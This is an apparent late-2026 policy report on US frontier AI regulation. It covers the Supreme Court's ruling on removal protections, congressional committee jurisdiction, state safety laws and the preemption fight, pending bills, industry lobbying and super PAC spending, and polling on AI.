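The president can fire the head of any of the four candidate departments. Congress used to be able to choose instead a commission whose members the president could remove only for a good reason, but the Supreme Court largely ended that option on June 29, 2026.

The case began when Trump fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in March 2025. The law allowed this only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", but he told them their service didn't fit his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued, and a 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*, supported her claim.

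The Supreme Court overruled that precedent by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who can't be accountable for officials he can't remove. The three dissenters replied that the Constitution doesn't mention removal and that independent agencies have existed since 1887.

The decision directly concerned only the FTC, but its reasoning almost certainly applies to an AI licensing commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists three things the Court treats as executive power: issuing rules that bind private parties, deciding cases inside the agency, and suing on behalf of the United States. An AI regulator would probably do at least two of them.

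On the same day, the Court upheld job protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve by five votes to four. Cleary Gottlieb's *Humphrey’s Executor Overturned* (2026) traces this exception to the country's first national banks, which the founding generation wanted to keep out of politics. An AI agency has no such history, and even other financial regulators lack the exception. Gargano's *New Supreme Court ruling creates streamlined path for President Trump* (2026) reports that the Slaughter decision affects the agencies that insure deposits at banks and credit unions.

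#### What Congress can still do

Congress can require the Senate to confirm the agency's leaders, and it can set rules for how the agency makes decisions. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority to act. If an AI commission had three members from the president's party and two from the other, and needed four votes to act, the president's party couldn't act without a vote from the other party.

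But the president could now fire the two opposition members, and the remaining three could never reach the four votes needed to act. If the law required approval before release, no new model could go on the market. If the commission could only issue emergency orders, it couldn't stop any model, so a president who opposed regulation could disable it by firing those two members. Congress would have to decide in advance what happens to a model when the commission can't act.

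Congress could also separate testing a model from deciding whether it can be released. The Supreme Court left room for officials protected from removal at an agency that exercises no executive power, though it didn't define "executive power". A body that only tested models and published the results might qualify. Its members couldn't block a release, but the president would find it harder to hide an alarming result.

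Congress could also employ the experts itself. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, wants to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until 1995 and would work independently of the executive branch (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). The office could tell lawmakers when a regulator was ignoring evidence but couldn't enforce anything.

### Why so many committees have a claim

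The choice of agency also affects which committees handle a bill, because each committee oversees particular departments and subjects:

| Subject | Senate committee | House committee |
|---|---|---|
| AI testing and standards | Commerce, Science, and Transportation | Energy and Commerce; Science, Space, and Technology |
| Export controls on chips | Banking | Foreign Affairs |
| Cyber defense | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Homeland Security |
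| Crimes, lawsuits and antitrust | Judiciary | Judiciary |
| Military AI | Armed Services | Armed Services |

In the House, a bill can go to several committees. The FRONTIER Act went to Energy and Commerce, which deals with interstate commerce and consumer protection, and to Science, which oversees NIST. Either committee can delay the bill unless the Speaker sets a deadline. The Senate normally sends a bill only to the committee that handles its main subject, so a sponsor can sometimes avoid an unfriendly chair by writing the bill to put a different department in charge.

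The Senate Commerce Committee handles the largest share of the Senate's AI bills. By January 2026, it had received about 37 percent of those in the current Congress, compared with 16 and 9 percent for the next two committees, according to Kraus (2026), in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*. It also oversees the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI.

Cruz was negotiating an AI safety bill with Thune and Klobuchar. As chair, he canceled a markup planned for before the August recess because he wanted to concentrate on child safety, Stan reported. By late September the talks had stalled, and Cruz said any markup would have to wait until after the election because the two parties hadn't agreed on a text (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A Democrat will take over as chair in January.

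#### Hickenlooper's select committee

Some Democrats want a committee devoted to AI. Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan select committee in September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposed a similar committee, which would study national security, jobs, children, privacy, civil rights, elections, critical infrastructure and energy, according to his office. Nearly every existing committee already works on at least one of these subjects.

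On November 19, Hickenlooper wrote to Schumer and Van Hollen, who were competing to lead the Senate Democrats, and asked them to consider the proposal for a select committee with the "power and resources" to help the Senate keep up with AI (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He said it could complement the existing committees and keep public attention on AI.

The letter doesn't specify whether the committee could write bills. If it could send them to the floor, one group of senators could settle questions now split among several committees, but the existing chairs would lose some of their power. A committee limited to holding hearings would leave the chairs' authority intact, though Commerce, Judiciary and the others would still divide the legislation among themselves.

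Cruz objects to creating a new committee, and his own committee, Commerce, has the most to lose from one. There is also a practical argument against it, because Commerce already has staff who know the subject and has spent months on a bill. A new committee would have to choose members, hire people and agree on rules. If that took four months, it would use up a sixth of the two-year Congress.

Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported that Democrats disagreed about the best approach. Van Hollen preferred a bipartisan joint committee, with members from both chambers, and more oversight by the existing committees. A joint committee might reduce the differences between House and Senate bills, but both chambers would have to agree to create it. Schumer's office said he had been working for months with the incoming Democratic committee chairs. His victory on December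 1 makes it more likely that the existing committees will keep control.

Hickenlooper also wrote that the committee would help position Democrats as the party Americans trust on AI. This may have appealed to the Democrats he was writing to, but it gives Republicans a reason to suspect that the committee would be used for campaigning. Giving both parties equal membership and control over subpoenas would help ease that suspicion, though it would also let either party block an investigation.

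House Democrats have their own panel on AI, which includes Lieu. It was developing policies for a possible Democratic majority, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). The panel said the Obernolte-Trahan draft did not "meet the enormity of the moment". Bullock thought this criticism was unfair because nobody in Congress had yet offered a better framework.

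### What California, New York and Illinois require

While Congress negotiated, three states passed laws on frontier AI. Each law requires large developers to publish a safety plan, and much of the wording is nearly identical.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation.

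The law sets few standards for the quality of a safety plan. Bullock gives the example of Musk's company xAI, which complied by publishing a brief plan that describes its safeguards in general terms. California has no realistic way to make xAI provide as much detail as its competitors do.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and is somewhat stricter than California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and repeat violations can bring fines of up to $3 million. The state's Department of Financial Services can write some rules that add detail to the act, but it may struggle to supervise software companies based in California.

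Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, adds outside audits. The auditors must show "demonstrated competence" and follow generally accepted standards, but few exist yet for AI auditing. The law gives no state agency explicit power to specify the details, and the developers pay the auditors, so Bullock expects the audits to become lenient. The FRONTIER Act's licensing rules could counter this leniency for the largest developers.

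### The fight over preemption

Congress has argued since 2025 about whether a federal law should replace these state laws or add to them:

| Proposal | Effect on state law | Federal safety rules in exchange | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 budget provision | Ten-year moratorium on most AI rules | None | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| December 2025 executive order | Lawsuits and pressure against laws the administration dislikes | None | In force, but can't repeal a state law |
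| Obernolte-Trahan draft and July bill | Three-year preemption of laws on AI development | Audits and incident reports | In committee |
| Thune-Klobuchar-Cruz draft | Overrides state AI laws | Duty of care and power to block models | No published text |
| SAFE AI Act | Lets states adopt stronger protections | Government testing and standards | Discussion draft |

#### From the moratorium to the executive order

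The 99-to-1 vote makes the opposition to preemption look stronger than it was. Cruz had championed the moratorium and tried to save it by negotiating a five-year version with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who worried about her state's law against AI imitations of musicians. After their deal collapsed, Cruz himself voted to remove the provision. Because the moratorium had no federal safety rules attached, voting against it didn't mean rejecting all preemption.

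Supporters of preemption then tried to add it to the annual defense bill. When that failed too, Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 against state laws that "threaten to stymie innovation" (quoted in Kraus). He told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. But a president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so the companies still had to follow SB 53.

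#### Three years without state laws on AI development

Obernolte had supported the moratorium and spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. In exchange for federal audits and incident reports, she accepted a three-year halt to state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models.

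Trahan's office said the June draft would "federalize" the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards, Roll Call reported. The office acknowledged that the draft would also displace a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on labeling AI-generated content.

The draft's effect could be much wider. It defined development to include training, fine-tuning and pre-release testing. Bullock thinks courts would look at what a state law does in practice, because the Supreme Court did so in a 2012 case about pork. California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that couldn't walk, and the Court held that the ban was in practice an order to slaughterhouses, which federal law didn't allow states to give.

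By the same reasoning, a state law on children's chatbots might be invalid if a company could obey it only by training its model differently. Bullock is almost certain that the draft, which is meant to prevent AI catastrophes, would also override parts of a Texas law against building AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material.

#### The case for one national rule

Cruz often points to the 1990s, when the internet grew rapidly under light federal regulation. Kraus finds this history too simple, since the government also sued Microsoft and passed a children's privacy law. He takes the argument about conflicting rules more seriously. Expanding European companies may have to deal with 27 national systems, and American companies could eventually face 50 state systems.

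So far, the state laws on frontier AI conflict little. A company that reports an incident within New York's 72-hour deadline will also meet California's 15-day deadline. Serious conflict would arise if one state required something that another prohibited, or if several states each required their own approval before release.

Bullock makes a better argument for federal control. The federal government has far more money, technical staff and experience with complex rules than any state, and only it can realistically handle classified evidence about weapons. This is a strong reason for Congress to act, but it doesn't by itself require Congress to stop the states from acting too.

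#### The case for letting states go further

Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn a floor into a ceiling. A federal floor is a standard every company must meet, but states can demand more. For example, if federal law gave companies 72 hours to file a report, a state could require it within 24. A federal ceiling would prevent states from setting a deadline shorter than 72 hours.

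States have also passed AI laws much faster than Congress has. If five developers each released six models a year, 90 new models would appear during a three-year preemption. States could not respond to a danger that nobody foresaw when Congress wrote the law, and Congress might not either.

Licensed audits under the FRONTIER Act might not start for 18 months. If preemption took effect on the first day, Illinois's audit requirement would end long before the full federal system replaced it. Congress could avoid this gap by leaving each state rule in force until its federal replacement is working.

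In their November outline, the SAFE AI Act's sponsors chose a federal minimum that states could exceed, so companies would still have to follow laws from 50 state legislatures. Bullock would prefer that Congress replace only the state rules on catastrophic risk that federal law duplicates. He thinks most AI safety advocates who oppose the June draft would support it in exchange, or at least stop fighting it.

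The Supreme Court's decision on removal gives states another argument. A president can fire the head of a federal AI agency who acts against a favored company, but can't fire the attorney general of California. Letting state attorneys general enforce the federal rules, as Trahan's office proposed in June, would keep some enforcement independent of the president under a single national standard. They could sue companies that broke the rules, but would have little to enforce if the federal agency wrote weak ones.

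## Votes, industry money and public opinion

As of December 5, 2026, neither chamber of Congress had passed any of the frontier AI bills, so Congress had not settled which agencies or states should oversee AI developers. Only the Chip Security Act, which concerns exported hardware, was close to passing.

| Proposal | Lead sponsors | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Before two House committees; Trahan proposed revisions on November 19 |
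| Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Introduced in September 2025; the sponsors asked for a vote a year later |
| Thune-Klobuchar-Cruz draft | Two Republicans, one Democrat | No published text; talks stalled in September |
| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs (D), Beyer (D), Maloy (R) | Discussion draft of December 2 |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (D) | Introduced December 3 |
| Lieu-Moran shutdown bill | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Unveiled in July |
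| Data Center Moratorium Act | Sanders (I), Ocasio-Cortez (D) | Introduced in the Senate in March |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Unveiled September 23 |
| Chip Security Act | Huizenga (R) in the House | Approved 42 to 0 in committee; leaders agreed to add it to the defense bill |

The FRONTIER Act also has four cosponsors, whom *Congress moves at tech pace* lists as Peters, Franklin, Subramanyam and Houchin. With them, the bill's sponsors are evenly split between the parties, but Trahan's revisions may change that. Hashim and colleagues report that her new version, like the SAFE and MONITOR bills, would leave stronger state laws in place, which they call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The change should please the Democrats who disliked the earlier texts, but Obernolte wanted preemption, and other Republicans may too.

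### Why the September push failed

The warnings from inside the industry reached Congress just before its recess. Speaker Johnson signaled that the House would not act before the six-week break, which ran past Election Day (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Hawley and Blumenthal still pressed congressional leaders for a vote, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Senators also had to finish a budget and an election security bill. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, asked the Associated Press, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

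Kennedy's bill would require a kill switch controlled by the companies rather than the government, and he planned to ask the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, Everett and Gold reported. He thought any AI bill other than his own "would be impossible" before the election and probably for the rest of the year. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. A single objection is enough to block such an attempt, however many senators support the bill, so these failures are very weak evidence of how the Senate would have voted.

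The calendar doesn't fully explain the lack of a vote. As majority leader, Thune had more control over the Senate's schedule than anyone else, and he was negotiating a bill himself, but he and his partners couldn't agree on a text. With several rival bills and no vote on any of them, members could call for action on AI without having to accept a particular set of rules.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Solender similarly notes that Congress passed large bipartisan laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. The AI break-ins of 2026 alarmed people but did limited damage. A worse accident might push Congress to advance a bill within weeks, but it would then be writing complicated rules in a hurry.

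Little time remains before the current Congress ends on January 3. If a bill reaches Trump after about December 22, he could also kill it by not signing it, provided Congress adjourns before his ten days to sign it are up. Congress cannot override this "pocket veto".

The deadline matters even for the Chip Security Act. Its House sponsor, Bill Huizenga of Michigan, lost his seat in November (White 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). If Congress dropped the provision from the defense bill, someone else would have to sponsor it next year.

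### The votes in the next Congress

Democrats had won at least 258 House seats by November 22, according to Scripps News' *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992* (2026). NBC News expected the final count to be 259 to 176, Stevenson (2026), in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*, reported. The 56 senators in the Democratic caucus include two independents. If every member votes and every Democrat supports a bill, the numbers are:

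| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 of 44 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 of 176 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 of 44 |

The House is no longer much of an obstacle, because Democratic leaders will decide which bills come up and can pass one even if they lose 41 of their own members. Passing a bill in the Senate is harder. Overriding a presidential veto would be harder still, since it would take the votes of a quarter of Senate Republicans and more than a sixth of House Republicans.

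A bill that can win the 60 Senate votes needed to end a filibuster may also be close to the 67 needed to override a veto. Sarah Binder, a political scientist who studies the filibuster, told Stevenson that a bill moderate enough to win four Republicans might attract a dozen or more, because few senators are near the political middle. With 12 Republicans, a bill would have 68 votes. But some of the 12 would probably be unwilling to override a president of their own party, even if they had voted for the bill.

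A bill aimed at those Republicans would look more like the FRONTIER Act than the Sanders-Casar ban. Democrats might prefer a stricter bill that Trump would veto, because the veto could help them in the 2028 election. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute expects them to do this with some popular proposals. Casey Burgat, a former Congressional Research Service specialist, sees little room for bipartisan lawmaking now. An AI bill could therefore pass the House in 2027 mainly as a campaign message.

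Congress could also attach AI rules to a bill that the president badly wants, as congressional leaders are trying to do with the Chip Security Act. Presidents sometimes veto such bills anyway. In December 2020 Trump vetoed the annual defense bill, partly because it left social media companies' legal protections in place. Congress overrode him because the rest of the bill had overwhelming support, so a modest AI provision in a popular bill might survive a veto that would defeat it as a separate bill.

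#### What Democrats can do without a law

From January, Democratic committee chairs can subpoena documents and call witnesses without the president's approval. They could, for instance, demand a company's internal records of a break-in, which would give Congress some of the evidence that a reporting law would produce. But a subpoena covers only what the committee knows to ask for, and it doesn't require the company to report future incidents.

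The Senate can also refuse to confirm Trump's nominees. Burgat called confirmations "the number one thing that is unilaterally in Democrats' control". Democrats could offer to confirm some nominees in exchange for Trump's signature on an AI bill.

A long standoff over nominees could weaken an AI law. Michael Thorning of the Bipartisan Policy Center thinks the Senate may consider "none or close to no" Trump nominees over the next two years. The FRONTIER Act's new Under Secretary of Commerce would presumably need Senate confirmation. If the post stayed empty, an acting official might have to write the most important rules.

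### What the companies want

Musk supported Amodei's and Altman's calls for a slowdown in September. Altman had already asked Congress for licensing in 2023, although Rahm Emanuel, a former White House chief of staff, told the Associated Press he had never seen an industry ask for regulation. The companies have asked for rules in general but have found it harder to agree on a bill.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation in June 2026. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, which marked up the plan line by line, it would require frontier models to pass a CAISI review before release, create a new industry of private assessors, and hold developers liable for severe harms with "no blanket safe harbor". Without that legal shield for companies that follow the rules, a developer could pass the government's checks and still lose in court.

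OpenAI also supports the FRONTIER Act, but its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are among the largest donors to Leading the Future, a political network that campaigns for light regulation. The Brockmans' donations are not OpenAI's own lobbying, and the two positions partly overlap because Leading the Future wants one national rulebook and the July version of the bill would have displaced state laws on AI development. Trahan's revisions remove much of that overlap, so OpenAI's support will mean more if it still backs the bill without preemption.

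#### Anthropic

Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company stipulated that the money could not be spent on elections. Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to the network.

In Hashim's view, Anthropic's draft bill was less ambitious than the company's public warnings. A charitable explanation is that Anthropic wrote a bill it thought Republicans might pass. The bill would also change little for Anthropic, which already does most of what the milder bills require.

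A November 18 statement organized by the Center for AI Safety accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. By November 24 the organizers had counted more than 1,000 signatures. The statement appeared a day before Anthropic sold shares to the public, so investors as well as lawmakers were likely to notice it. It is poor evidence of support for any bill, because people who wanted Anthropic to stop and people who wanted it to drop its warnings could both sign.

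#### Nvidia, Google, Meta and investors

Public and private positions differ most clearly on chip tracking. Nvidia's trade group publicly doubted that it was feasible, but according to Representative Bill Foster, Nvidia privately said it was.

Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the voluntary accord in September. The accord contains no requests to Congress, so signing it is weak evidence of which bill the companies would accept. Meta also set up its own super PACs in 2025 to support industry-friendly state candidates.

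Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $25 million to the Leading the Future network. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, says the network aims to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who push them.

Lobbying reports can't fully resolve these contradictions. Companies must disclose how much they spend each quarter and which bills they discuss with officials, but not which side they take. If a company praises a bill in a press release and then asks committee staff to weaken it, its filing will look the same as if it had asked them to strengthen it.

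### The campaign money

Leading the Future and Public First are networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Each network has one arm for each party. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, citing White's tracker, that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections.

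Leading the Future started in August 2025 with what WIRED described as a war chest of around $100 million. Much of that was probably in pledges. The main committee's own report to the Federal Election Commission, filed by Leading the Future (2026), shows this for the first three months of 2026:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cash on January 1 | $39.3 million |
| Raised | $25.2 million |
| Spent | $13.4 million |
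| Cash on March 31 | $51.1 million |

The network planned to spend $125 million on the elections, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). In early March it supported three Republicans in House primaries with at least $500,000 each, and all three won. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that the network had backed candidates in nearly 30 races by June.

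#### One primary in Manhattan

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a state legislator who had helped write New York's RAISE Act. He was running in the June Democratic primary for the 12th Congressional District. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the two networks' total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Fortune (2026) gives a total of $27 million, which includes spending by other pro-safety groups.

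Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who won with 39 percent of the vote. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so his win was not a clear victory for Leading the Future. He told both companies on election night, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

Bores later said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's investigation. If he is right, the network gave many more voters a reason to think about AI regulation while removing one of its advocates from the race.

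#### The general election

After the primaries, the networks became more cautious. They had spent $50.7 million on primaries, but Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank.

The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

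Some of the money is hard to trace. Sledge reported that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules.

The results look bad for the AI industry, but some of the most quoted figures mainly reflect the crypto industry. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by November 4. Crypto groups accounted for about $170 million of the $250 million, so her count mostly shows how their candidates did.

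A high win rate can overstate the effect of a group's spending. Fairshake, the main crypto network, won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future's three victories in March are similarly weak evidence. The seats were safely Republican, so whoever won those primaries was almost certain to enter Congress, and three races are too few to show that the money made the difference.

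Super PACs might also influence votes in Congress without changing any election result. A representative who has seen $8 million spent against one candidate may avoid the subject. White thinks crypto groups get much of their leverage from such fear and that their losses have reduced it. The same may be true of Leading the Future, though $20 million is still enough to frighten a candidate in an inexpensive primary.

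### What people tell pollsters

In a September AP-NORC poll of US adults, 64 percent said AI was moving too fast, 27 percent said the speed was about right, and 8 percent said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In a Quinnipiac poll that month, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Our World in Data, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*).

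The level of concern depends on the question and on who answers it. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five differently worded national polls of adults from 2026, in which 55 to 77 percent said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. A September poll of voters found a lower figure, about half, according to *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026). *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that more than half of the voters in another survey, in October, opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

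These results are consistent enough to show that people other than activists are worried about AI, but they don't measure support for any particular bill. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast might want safety audits, a pause, or just fewer data centers nearby.

The AP-NORC poll also asked what the government should treat as important:

| Goal | Share who called it extremely or very important |
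|---|---|
| Keeping AI under human control | About 8 in 10 |
| Protecting American workers | About 8 in 10 |
| Promoting technological innovation | About half |
| Competing with China | Slightly less than half |

Respondents ranked competition with China low, which is awkward for opponents of a slowdown because their main argument depends on it. But the poll let respondents call every goal important, so they didn't have to choose between goals. Pollsters could learn more by asking whether people would accept a one-year pause if it gave China a 25 percent chance of taking the lead, and then varying the numbers. They could also describe the FRONTIER Act and the superintelligence ban to separate groups and compare the answers.

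### Whether concern about AI changes votes

Voters who worry about AI don't necessarily reward politicians who act on it. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, though some of that may reflect general opinions of Trump. Few people thought either party had an advantage on the issue, so voters who wanted stricter rules had no obvious party to choose.

Suppose that 64 percent of voters think AI is moving too fast, but only 4 percent choose a candidate mainly because of it. If three-quarters of that small group prefer the candidate who wants stricter rules, that candidate gains 3 percent of the electorate and the opponent gains 1 percent:

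3 − 1 = 2 percentage points

That would decide only a very close race. A senator with a 15-point lead could safely ignore the issue, despite the 64 percent.

In Fortune's tally of the closest midterm races, which Stan cites, most Republicans backed by either Public First or Leading the Future lost. That makes it hard to believe Public First's claim that the results were "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". If voters had been punishing candidates for opposing AI rules, Public First's Republicans should have done noticeably better than Leading the Future's. Both groups more likely lost because 2026 was a terrible year for Republicans, whatever their views on AI.

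Comparisons are also complicated because the networks chose whom to support. A super PAC may avoid a weak candidate or spend heavily to rescue a losing one. To estimate the effect of a candidate's position on AI, researchers would need to compare candidates from the same party in similar districts, or interview voters before and after they saw the advertisements. They would also need to separate the effect of the position from that of the money spent.

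The local ballot measures are better evidence, because people were voting directly on AI facilities. Stan reported that voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 measures on November 3. This is striking even considering that places with angry residents are more likely to hold such votes. But people can oppose a data center because of their electricity bills without having an opinion on whether the Commerce Department should license frontier models.

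Many members of Congress will act on what they think happened, even without a precise estimate. A Republican who believes Graham lost her seat because of AI may be more willing to support a safety bill, even if that belief is mistaken. The first good test of this will be a recorded vote in the new Congress, especially if Republicans from competitive states break with Trump.
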